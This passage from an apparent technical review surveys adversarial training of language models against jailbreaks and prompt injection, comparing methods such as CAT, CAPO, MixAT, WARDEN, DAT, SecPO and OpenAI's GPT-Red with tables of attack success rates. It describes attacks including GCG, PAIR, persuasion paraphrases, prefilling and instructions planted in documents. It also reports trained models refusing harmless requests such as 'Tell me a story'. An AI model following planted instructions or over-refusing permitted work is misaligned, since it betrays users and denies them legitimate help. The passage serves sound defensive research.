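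The gradient steps use only the signs of the gradient, as FGSM does, even though the bound is Euclidean. The Frank–Wolfe oracle for this set would move each token's embedding a distance ε along its own gradient, because the bound applies to each token separately.

CAPO, the second method, has no utility part and uses no ordinary conversations. Instead, it compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. Let h be the change in the log-ratio of refusal to harmful reply:

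h = log [p(refusal | x + δ) / p(harmful reply | x + δ)] − log [p₀(refusal | x) / p₀(harmful reply | x)]

Here p₀ is the original model's probability, measured without an attack because attacking this frozen copy too made training unstable. CAPO minimises (h − 1/(2β))², so the target for h is 1/(2β). With β = 0.25 the target is 2, which means the ratio under attack should be e², or about 7.4, times the original ratio. If the original model is half as likely to refuse as to give the harmful reply, the trained model should be 3.7 times as likely to refuse as to give the harmful reply, even under attack. Unlike the away part of CAT, this loss penalises overshooting the target, which limits the drift towards refusing everything.

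Both methods use low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two narrow matrices to each weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 64, this means training about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This reduces the work of updating the weights, but every attack step still runs the whole model.

### How much cheaper is it?

Xhonneux and colleagues compared the methods by counting forward and backward passes.

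| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Model updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes in the whole training | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per update on one A100 | 1,568 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

An attack on the embeddings therefore takes 128.5 times fewer passes than an R2D2 attack. Over the whole training, CAPO uses 299 times less computation than R2D2, which is the paper's headline figure. CAT uses about 708 times less, because most of its training examples need no attack.

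These totals assume that R2D2 makes 2,000 updates with 32 attacks each, as in its published code. The HarmBench paper describes 500 updates with eight attacks each, which is one-sixteenth as many attacks. With the paper's settings, R2D2's searches would take about 10.3 million passes, roughly 19 times CAPO's total and 44 times CAT's.

Comparing training time gives a different ratio. At 3.2 seconds per update, CAT takes about 42 minutes on one A100, while Mazeika and colleagues needed 128 GPU-hours, about 185 times as much GPU time. The programs also differed in other ways. For example, CAT stored the model's weights at low precision during training. Embedding attacks clearly take much less computation, but the exact ratio depends on the settings and the unit of measurement.

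With one attack step instead of ten, CAPO would take 138,240 passes in total, a quarter of the original number. One step worked about as well as ten against GCG on Gemma 2B.

### Robustness and usefulness by model

Xhonneux and colleagues tested five open models with two to seven billion weights, all from 2023 or 2024. In the table, MMLU scores are percentages of correct answers, and the last three columns give attack success rates. AutoDAN is an attack that improves prompts with a genetic algorithm.

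| Model and training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65% | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B, original | 38.9 | 5.76 | 100% | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 38.3 | 4.64 | 100% | 5% | 5% | 15% |
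| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 37.5 | 4.58 | 100% | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100% | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100% | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 43.2 | 6.27 | 97.5% | 42.5% | 10% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 43.0 | 6.04 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Zephyr 7B, original | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100% | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 56.7 | 5.51 | 99% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
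| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

The paper's table labels the Zephyr result as CAPO, but the text and the training settings describe it as CAT. The text also gives R2D2's rate under PAIR as 40% instead of 60%.

Training on embedding perturbations sharply reduced GCG's success on every model, even though it never included a GCG attack. Protection against PAIR varied much more, from none on Phi-3-Mini with CAT to complete with CAPO.

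The test set has only 40 harmful requests, so an attack that never succeeds on it could still have a true success rate of about 7%. R2D2's zero here is therefore consistent with its 5.9% in the HarmBench tests, and CAPO's perfect scores on Phi-3-Mini don't mean that the attacks can never succeed.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. They suggest that embedding attacks, which are faster, could replace GCG when testing robustness. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what one would expect from only four models, which are too few to establish a general rule.

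To check for misleading gradients, they also attacked the embeddings with no limit on the size of the perturbation. This broke every model, so the gradients were still useful to an attacker.

### Why R2D2 refused "Tell me a story"

The harmless requests in the table had the same style as the harmful ones used in training, with openings such as "Tell me" or "Give me detailed instructions". R2D2's model answered only 17 of 40. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The same polite wording could also get it to comply with a harmful request, so the model had partly learned to refuse a style of phrasing instead of harmful content.

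Standard tests missed this problem partly because standard programs for MMLU leave out the chat template, the fixed set of markers that normally separates the user's words from the model's. A model can therefore refuse most requests in conversation and still score well on MMLU.

When Xhonneux and colleagues asked 5,700 MMLU questions with the template, R2D2's model refused 308 and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, while the other CAT and CAPO models refused at most 20. On Zephyr, CAT's advantage over R2D2 was therefore much smaller for exam questions than for short commands. All these models were trained on a single refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that", which may make them more likely to overuse it.

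### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the model. Let f be the part of the model below a chosen layer and g the part above it. CAT perturbs the embeddings before both parts, while latent training perturbs the output of f:

training loss = L(g(f(x) + δ), desired reply)

Later layers represent more abstract features of the text. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes the aim of latent adversarial training as finding hidden failures without needing examples of the inputs that trigger them.

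Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted, so that δ raises the probability of a particular harmful reply. They perturbed four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own Euclidean bound, and only at the prompt's token positions. Training with an untargeted attack, which only made the refusal less likely, did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

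The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B Chat. A prefilling attack supplies the beginning of the model's reply. The last column compares the number of passes with that of ordinary refusal training.

| Training | MMLU | Ordinary requests answered | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 97.6% | 17.7% | 27.7% | 16.8% | – |
| Refusal training, no attack | 45.6 | 93.6% | 12.2% | 10.6% | 21.0% | 1 |
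| R2D2 | 44.1 | 93.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 0.7% | 6,558 |
| Embedding perturbations | 44.8 | 94.4% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 9 |
| Embedding and hidden-layer perturbations | 45.4 | 96.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 9 |

Most of the improvement came from perturbing the embeddings. Perturbing the hidden layers as well lowered GCG's success a little further, but the differences under PAIR and prefilling were within the variation between runs. The MT-Bench score also fell slightly. The number of passes stayed the same because one backward pass gives the gradients for all the perturbed layers.

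The R2D2 model answered almost 94% of ordinary requests here, far more than in the tests by Xhonneux and colleagues or Lan and colleagues. The starting model may explain some of the difference, because this experiment began with a model that had already learned when to refuse, while the other two began with a base model that had not.

Counting passes can also be misleading. By that measure, R2D2 took over 700 times as much computation as latent training, but Sheshadri and colleagues measured only about 36 times as many GPU hours. The count doesn't account for the fact that graphics cards can process many candidates at the same time.

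Several model updates can reuse the same attack. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), each round of latent training takes 16 PGD steps to find the perturbation and then updates the model four times. The four updates therefore take 20 backward passes, compared with 68 if each had its own attack.

Another method, ReFAT, replaces the gradient search with a fixed operation that removes a "refusal feature" from the model's hidden layers. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) estimates this feature as the difference between the model's average hidden vectors for harmful and for harmless requests. Jailbreaks tend to suppress the feature, and removing it closely approximates the worst-case attack. ReFAT trains the model to refuse even when the feature is missing.

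### A theory of why embedding attacks help

Robustness to small embedding perturbations does not obviously carry over to real tokens, because changing a token moves its embedding much further. Two perpendicular embeddings of average length are about 1.41 average lengths apart, which is 14 times a perturbation bound of 0.1 average lengths and 28 times a bound of 0.05.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies the question in a much simpler model. The prompt contains N solved examples, each a vector x with a number y, followed by a new x whose y the model must predict. Within a prompt, y is always the same linear function of x. The model multiplies each x by a matrix W to get an embedding Wx, then applies one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in chat models.

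During training, the attack moves each example's embedding by up to ε. In the test, it moves the last M examples by up to ρ before the model embeds them, which roughly corresponds to adding an adversarial suffix to a prompt. The singular values of W, σ₁ to σ_d, measure how much W stretches inputs in different directions. An input shift of length ρ moves the embedding by at most σ_max·ρ, where σ_max is the largest singular value, so a training attack of size ε covers every input shift of length up to ε/σ_max.

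The main theorem limits the error under the test attack:

error ≤ A · (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + B

A and B are constants. A larger ε increases the denominator and lowers the bound, so stronger attacks on the embeddings give a better guarantee against attacks on the input.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that the data are Gaussian, the attention is linear, and training starts from specially chosen weights and minimises an upper bound on the real training loss. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the error and doesn't show that the error falls as ε grows.

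Another problem is that training changes W. If its singular values grow in proportion to ε, the fraction in the bound stays the same and the larger attack brings no benefit. Miyato and colleagues normalised word embeddings in 2016 to prevent this kind of growth. The theory therefore plausibly explains the transfer but does not guarantee it for a real chat model.

Because the bound is lower when no singular value is very large or very small, Fu and Wang proposed ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the spread of the singular values:

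penalty = β · [(σ₁ − average)² + … + (σ_d − average)²]

They tested it on six models with 100 harmful requests, running each attack prompt five times. They measured usefulness by having a judge model compare the answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The table gives GCG's success rate and the percentage of comparisons won.

| Model | GCG, original | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | Wins, original | Wins, CAT | Wins, ER-CAT |
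|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 16.4 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 16.8 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

ER-CAT did not improve both usefulness and robustness on any model. On Vicuna and Mistral, it made the answers better but GCG slightly more successful. On the other four, it made the answers worse but GCG less successful. Some of these trades were favourable. Vicuna, for example, gained 28 points in usefulness and lost four in robustness. But Llama 3.1 lost 16 points in usefulness and gained one in robustness.

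The experiment is also weak evidence for the theory, because the two methods differed in more than the penalty. Fu and Wang gave the refusal part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but 0.1 in ER-CAT, and the lower weight alone could make a model more helpful and less robust. Varying β between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect. ER-CAT took 9% to 36% longer to train.

The CAT results matter more for a developer. Mistral's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%, while its MMLU score fell only 3.6 points in the earlier experiments. The training settings were not identical, but multiple-choice tests don't measure whether a model still writes good answers.

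### Low-rank defences and smaller surrogate models

In July 2026, He and colleagues proposed two ways to make latent training lighter, one for the updates and one for the attack. They tested both methods on language models used as classifiers, so the results don't show how well a chat model would refuse.

For the updates, they froze the whole model and trained a small correction to the hidden vector h at one layer:

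corrected h = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R define a few directions in the hidden space. The correction replaces the part of h that lies in those directions with a learned value, Wh + b, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. This method, representation fine-tuning, trains only 0.007% to 0.02% as many parameters as the model has weights.

Correcting only the last token often fails to stop the attack, because attention carries information to it from earlier tokens. On Pythia 1.4B, GCG succeeded in 61% of attempts when the correction covered one token and in 26% when it covered the last 20. Placing the correction in a late layer also worked poorly.

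He and colleagues computed the attack's perturbation on a surrogate, a copy of the model with some neurons removed, and then applied it to the full model for training. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and removed the neurons with the lowest scores.

Removing 25% of the neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of its weights, reduced the computation per training step by about 20%. GCG's success rate rose from 26% to 33%, and to 89% when half the neurons were removed. When the 25% were chosen at random, it rose to 95%, almost the same as with no defence. Training can therefore still work with a slightly inaccurate attack, as long as the perturbation points in roughly the right direction.

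The next table compares standard latent training with the combination of both changes on film reviews. Computation is measured in trillions of arithmetic operations per training step.

| Model | Computation, standard | Computation, combined | GCG success, standard | GCG success, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 167.0 | 139.8 | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.4 | 39.2 | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 28.6 | 19.6 | 14% | 33% |

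The method reduced computation by 29.6% on average, measured time per step by 13% to 32%, and peak memory by 57% to 74%. But GCG attacks succeeded more than twice as often on every model, and over seven times as often on Llama. The memory saving could make the method worthwhile for a developer whose graphics card doesn't have enough memory for full latent training. For a developer who can already run full latent training, saving less than a third of the computation and time is a small benefit compared with the loss of robustness.

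## Attacks that embedding-space training leaves open

Training on embedding perturbations protects chat models well against GCG's token search but less reliably against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request. In tests with more attacks, CAT stops most of those that add strange strings to a request, but it often fails when the attacker asks for the same thing in different, ordinary words.

### Counting any successful attack

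Because an attacker needs only one method that works, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (*MixAT*, 2025) ran several attacks on each of 40 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if at least one succeeded. By this measure, the released CAT version of Zephyr 7B failed on 70% of requests, although GCG alone broke only 5%. Most of the failures came from PAIR, the similar TAP, and PAP, which uses persuasion strategies. All three reword the request, and each succeeded about 40% of the time.

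CAT did no better on newer and larger models. At least one attack succeeded on 82.5% of requests against Llama 3 8B, 92.5% against Qwen2.5 14B and 82.5% against Qwen2.5 32B.

Distance probably explains much of this. CAT trains the model on points close to the original request's embeddings. A paraphrase replaces most of the words and often changes the length, so it lies far outside that region.

### MixAT: perturbing a paraphrase

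MixAT moves the region instead of enlarging it. PAP first rewrites the harmful request x as a paraphrase x′, and CAT's gradient attack then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings:

attacked input = x′ + δ, where the length of δ is at most ε

By default, half the batches start from paraphrases and half from the original requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The last column is the percentage of prompts answered in XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones.

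| Model and training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 40.0 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Zephyr 7B, paraphrases only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT with GCG | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |
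| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 57.5 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, CAT | 30.0 | 72.5 | 5.0 | 92.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MixAT | 0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 40.4 |

The model remained vulnerable to GCG when trained only on paraphrases, and to paraphrases when trained only on perturbed embeddings. MixAT, which perturbs the paraphrases, also worked better than alternating between the two kinds of attack. When Dékány and colleagues varied the share of paraphrases from 10% to 90%, the any-attack rate on Zephyr ranged from 5% to 22.5% with MixAT and from 15% to 72.5% with alternation.

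The paraphrases take little computation. On two A100 graphics cards, MixAT trained Zephyr in 4 hours and CAT took 6 hours and 40 minutes. MixAT was faster only because it made 300 updates instead of 760, although each update took about 50% longer. The shorter schedule doesn't explain the difference in robustness, because CAT with the short schedule had an any-attack rate of 75%. Adding GCG attacks to 10% of the training examples halved MixAT's any-attack rate on Zephyr but made training take almost eight times as long.

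The exact rates are uncertain because the test used only 40 requests. When the researchers generated the attacks three times, MixAT's any-attack rate ranged from 12.5% to 17.5%, while the same CAT model's ranged from 40% to 70%. They also ran a test on 240 requests, leaving out GCG and human-written jailbreaks. MixAT's rate rose from zero on the original 40 requests to 6.7% on all 240, but CAT's was 56.2%, so MixAT kept its large advantage.

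Refusals of safe prompts remain a problem. On Llama 3 8B, the share of safe prompts answered fell from 98% to 40% with MixAT and to 48.4% with CAT. This share also varied widely with the random seed, at 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% in three MixAT runs on Zephyr.

### WARDEN: giving harder examples more weight

CAT and MixAT average the loss over all attacked examples, so a few serious failures can disappear among many easy successes. WARDEN, which Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leaves the attacks unchanged and gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss. It minimises the worst weighted average of the losses, with a limit on how far the weights may move from equality. This leads to:

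training loss = λr + (λ + κ) · log [average of exp(Lᵢ / (λ + κ))]

Here Lᵢ is the loss on example i, r is the limit on the change in weights, and κ is a constant that keeps the computation stable. The program either learns λ along with the model or finds its best value for each batch. In the resulting update, each example's weight is proportional to exp(Lᵢ / (λ + κ)).

Suppose three examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 3. Equal weighting would give the hard example 25% of the weight. It gets 33% when λ + κ = 5 and 71% when λ + κ = 1.

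Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN on top of three existing methods, CAT, CAPO and MixAT, using the same protocol for each. On Zephyr, four attacks had an average success rate of 85.6% against the original model, 5% against the released CAT model and 1.25% against MixAT. The table compares each method with and without WARDEN, using CAT and CAPO models that the researchers retrained. WARDEN finds the best λ for each batch with CAT and CAPO, and learns λ with MixAT.

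| Model | CAT | CAT + WARDEN | CAPO | CAPO + WARDEN | MixAT | MixAT + WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 7.5% | 6.25% | 22.6% | 12.1% | 1.25% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.0% | 5.75% | 44.1% | 20.6% | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.6% | 6.5% | 0% | 0.1% | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.25% | 4.5% | – | – | 3.1% | 1.25% |

WARDEN helped CAPO most where CAPO alone often failed, but some of its gains came with more refusals. On Llama 3 8B, CAT with a learned λ reduced the attack success rate to 0%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 100% to 65%. Finding λ for each batch avoided this drop and gave an attack success rate of 4.5%. The drop was larger on Zephyr, where adding WARDEN to CAPO cut the share answered from 97.5% to 47.5%, although Zhang and colleagues present Llama 3 as the main exception.

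The value of λ also mattered a great deal. With CAPO on Mistral, fixing λ at 5 gave a success rate of 53.6%, worse than CAPO without WARDEN.

The four attacks in this comparison were direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The comparison left out PAP, PAIR and TAP, which had broken CAT most often. The released CAT model's 5% is therefore compatible with the 70% in the MixAT tests, where the same four attacks averaged 3.75%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to existing examples doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

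### The distribution gap

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that the main problem is that the training prompts cover too little of what people might write. Most research has addressed a different problem, that the inner loop may not find the worst perturbation of each prompt. Poor coverage would explain why an adversarially trained model can resist an optimised attack but comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense.

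Distributional adversarial training (DAT) widens the set of training prompts. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to generate prompts that would plausibly precede a given harmful reply. For each type of harmful behaviour, it generates 1,000 prompts and keeps the 16 that work best against the model, for a total of 1,600. It then applies a slightly modified CAT to these prompts.

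The table shows attack success on Llama 3 8B across 100 harmful behaviours. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt, and the diffusion attack generates prompts the same way DAT does.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
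| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

On Qwen2.5 14B, the any-attack rate was 93% with CAT, 75% with MixAT and 18% with DAT. Evidently, DAT's generated prompts protect against the diffusion attack, and its perturbations protect against GCG and Best-of-N.

The comparison favours DAT, though, because the strongest test uses the kind of prompt DAT was trained on. Against GCG, DAT did slightly worse than CAT on Llama 3. The main comparison also leaves out translated and past-tense prompts, which motivated the work. The results are stronger evidence that MixAT's protection has gaps than that DAT has closed them. MixAT with GCG had an any-attack rate of 15% on Llama 3 in its developers' tests, and a single unfamiliar attack raised it to 77%.

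Both the number and the choice of prompts mattered. Increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from one to 16 lowered the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts instead, the attack succeeded 61% of the time, more often than after training on one effective prompt.

They also prove a bound. If the loss never exceeds M in size, and t is the average total variation distance between real and generated prompts (0 if the two distributions are identical, 1 if they don't overlap), then:

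|average attacked loss on real prompts − average attacked loss on generated prompts| ≤ 2Mt

If M is 10 and t is 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 2. But nobody can measure t for all harmful prompts. CAT's loss also has no lower limit, and Hu and colleagues removed the cutoffs that limit it. The theorem therefore supports the general idea but guarantees little about the models they trained.

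### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, unlike a jailbreak, the user is honest. The attacker plants an instruction in a document, email or web page, and a robust model should ignore that instruction and carry out the user's task.

*SecPO* tested whether perturbing embeddings helps defend against planted instructions. It built on Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains a model on fixed text attacks. Planted instructions succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B in 1.8% of cases after training on the fixed text alone, and in 2.2% to 7.0% after training with six versions of an embedding attack (three insertion points, each with five or ten steps). Some versions also damaged the model's other abilities. The model trained with ten steps and embeddings placed between sentences scored 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, compared with 46.7% after training on fixed text.

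These rates come from a test with fixed attacks, which is a poor guide to robustness. Meta-SecAlign's 1.8% on this test rose to between 85% and 95% when attackers could revise their text in response to the model. The test also ranked a better defence lower. Training on stronger text attacks with the same loss gave a slightly worse score on the fixed test, 2.3%, but reduced one adaptive attack's success from 89.1% to 29.2%. The experiment shows that the continuous versions did not improve the fixed-test score and sometimes made the model less useful, but not how they would have done against an adaptive attacker.

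### How SecPO trains a model

The paper's method searches for attacks made of real text. For each of 19,157 training examples, an attacker model proposes eight planted instructions, the current model responds, and a judge model scores the results. This repeats for 30 rounds, or 240 attempts per example, and training uses the best attack found. For Llama 3.1 8B, this took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs.

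SecPO also changes the loss. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a good reply to a bad one and compares it with a frozen copy of the original. Here the good reply carries out the user's task and the bad one follows the planted instruction. DPO shows the frozen copy the attacked input, on which that copy often prefers the bad reply. SecPO shows it the clean input instead:

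h = log [p(good | attacked) / p(bad | attacked)] − log [p₀(good | clean) / p₀(bad | clean)]

loss = −log σ(βh)

Here p₀ is the frozen copy's probability, β is a constant set to 0.1, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the frozen copy favours the good reply by 100 to 1 on a clean document but favours the bad one by 10 to 1 after an attack, while the model in training favours the good reply by 10 to 1 under attack. DPO compares the two models under attack, so h is log 100, or 4.6, and the model in training already scores much better than the frozen copy. SecPO compares the model in training under attack with the frozen copy on the clean document, so h is log 0.1, or −2.3, and the resulting update is about 1.4 times as large. CAPO also gives its frozen copy the clean input.

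The table shows success rates for three adaptive attacks that the researchers did not use in training. Genetic and TAP had up to 800 attempts per example, while PISmith, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, had ten.

| Model and training | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed attacks, DPO | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, searched attacks, DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
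| Llama 3.1 8B, searched attacks, SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, fixed attacks, DPO | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, saved attacks, DPO | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, saved attacks, SecPO | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

Both changes helped on both models. The Qwen model was trained on attacks saved from the Llama run, so no new search was needed, and training took 7 hours on eight H200s. Attacks found against one model can therefore help train another, at least with SecPO's loss. Each model's average score on six tests of ordinary ability stayed within a point of its original score.

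The robustness also carried over to AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. On 80 cases from AgentDojo, a test set for such agents, adaptive attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time against the SecPO-trained Qwen, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 81.3% against the original. The 8.8% is only seven cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 17%. Many of the attacks that still worked presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task.

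### Why embedding attacks may help less here

A harmful request is harmful however someone words it, so the model can learn to recognise its content, which small changes to the embeddings usually preserve. A planted instruction may be harmless in itself, so the model has to learn whose instruction it is. One training example in *SecPO* asks for an anagram of "fire". The model should provide one when the user asks, but ignore the request when it appears in a document.

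Moving a few embeddings may not teach that distinction. It can make the planted instruction more effective without giving it a new excuse or a more convincing connection to the user's task, whereas a text search can vary both. Embedding-space training might therefore teach the model to resist unusual vectors instead of instructions from the wrong source. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

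Another difference is that CAT slightly shifts the embedding of every token in a request, while the prompt-injection experiment inserted ten new embeddings. All six versions used DPO, the weaker of the two losses. A fairer test would apply CAT's small perturbations to the planted instructions found by text search, use SecPO's loss and measure the result with adaptive attacks. This is worth trying because MixAT succeeded with the same combination on jailbreaks.

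### Adaptive tests of deployed defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to break defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In some of their AgentDojo results, listed in *SecPO*, four defences added to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 89% to 99% of cases. These defences don't retrain the model, so the results provide little evidence about adversarial training. They do show how hard the SecPO-trained model's test was, because it used a reproduction of the same attack.

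On commercial models, this attack succeeded in 90% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.3% against GPT-5.5. In the earlier test, the success rate against GPT-5.2 was 86%. OpenAI had started using automated attackers in training by the time of GPT-5.5, which may explain part of the improvement, but GPT-5.5 also reasoned before answering when tested, unlike GPT-5.2.

### Adversarial training at OpenAI

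OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent so that they could be fixed. In July 2026, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues described a much larger effort at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*. They explain that models quickly overfit to fixed collections of attacks, which is similar to what Hu and colleagues argue about prompts. OpenAI therefore trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, together with a varied group of defender models.

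The attacker earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure. A defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. The rules limit the attacker to material that an outsider could plausibly control, such as one search result or downloaded file, and invalid attacks earn nothing. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new weaknesses. This is a min–max training loop like that of Mądry and colleagues, except that the attacks are written by a language model rather than computed with gradient steps.

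OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that its attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a test it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections (attacks in the user's own message). After this training, one family of attacks that had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 succeeded less than 10% of the time.

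The 0.05% is an average over single attempts by the attacker that supplied the training data. SecPO's 8.8% counts a case as broken if any of up to 800 attempts succeeds, so the two figures aren't comparable. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, 800 attempts would succeed at least once in 33% of cases. Real attempts are not independent, and the two tests use different kinds of injection, but the calculation shows how much the choice of measure can change the reported rate.

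OpenAI also found no loss of ordinary abilities and attributes the gain to better resistance, not to more refusals. The tests in *SecPO* suggest that not every developer has avoided trading usefulness for resistance. On a large set of fixed attacks against agents, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 in 2.2% of cases and against GPT-5.5 in 20.8%. But Opus completed only 58.2% of the users' tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed 71.2%. In a separate test without attacks, Opus completed 70.0% and GPT-5.5 83.3%, and *SecPO* attributes much of Opus's lower score to excessive refusals.

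## How robustness grows with training compute

More computation helps both developers, who can train on more attacks, and attackers, who can search for longer. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured both effects on language models that differ more than a thousandfold in size, then combined the results to estimate which side gains more.

### Models, tasks and attacks

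Howe and colleagues used ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Pythia is well suited to comparing model sizes because all its models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The researchers turned the models into classifiers and fine-tuned them on 20,000 examples per task.

Four of the six classification tasks were detecting spam, judging IMDB reviews, checking whether two passwords match, and picking the longer of two words. In the other two, called Helpful and Harmless, the model chose the better of two conversations with an assistant. In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests.

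All three attacks add tokens to the end of the text. The weakest tries random strings of ten tokens. GCG, the gradient-guided search, improves a ten-token string step by step. BEAST builds a 25-token string one token at a time, keeping the seven best partial strings at each stage. The attack success rate counts only examples that the model handled correctly before the attack.

### Size alone is not enough

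Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks and not on others. On IMDB, a ten-step GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on Spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. On the task of comparing word lengths, size made no clear difference.

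The refusal task was the exception, since every increase in size made the Qwen2.5 chat models more robust. These models had already gone through safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learned more from it.

### Longer attacks succeed more often

The effect of attack compute was much more regular. Let ρ be the attack success rate and κ the computation spent on attacking one example. The results roughly followed a straight line:

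log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log κ + b

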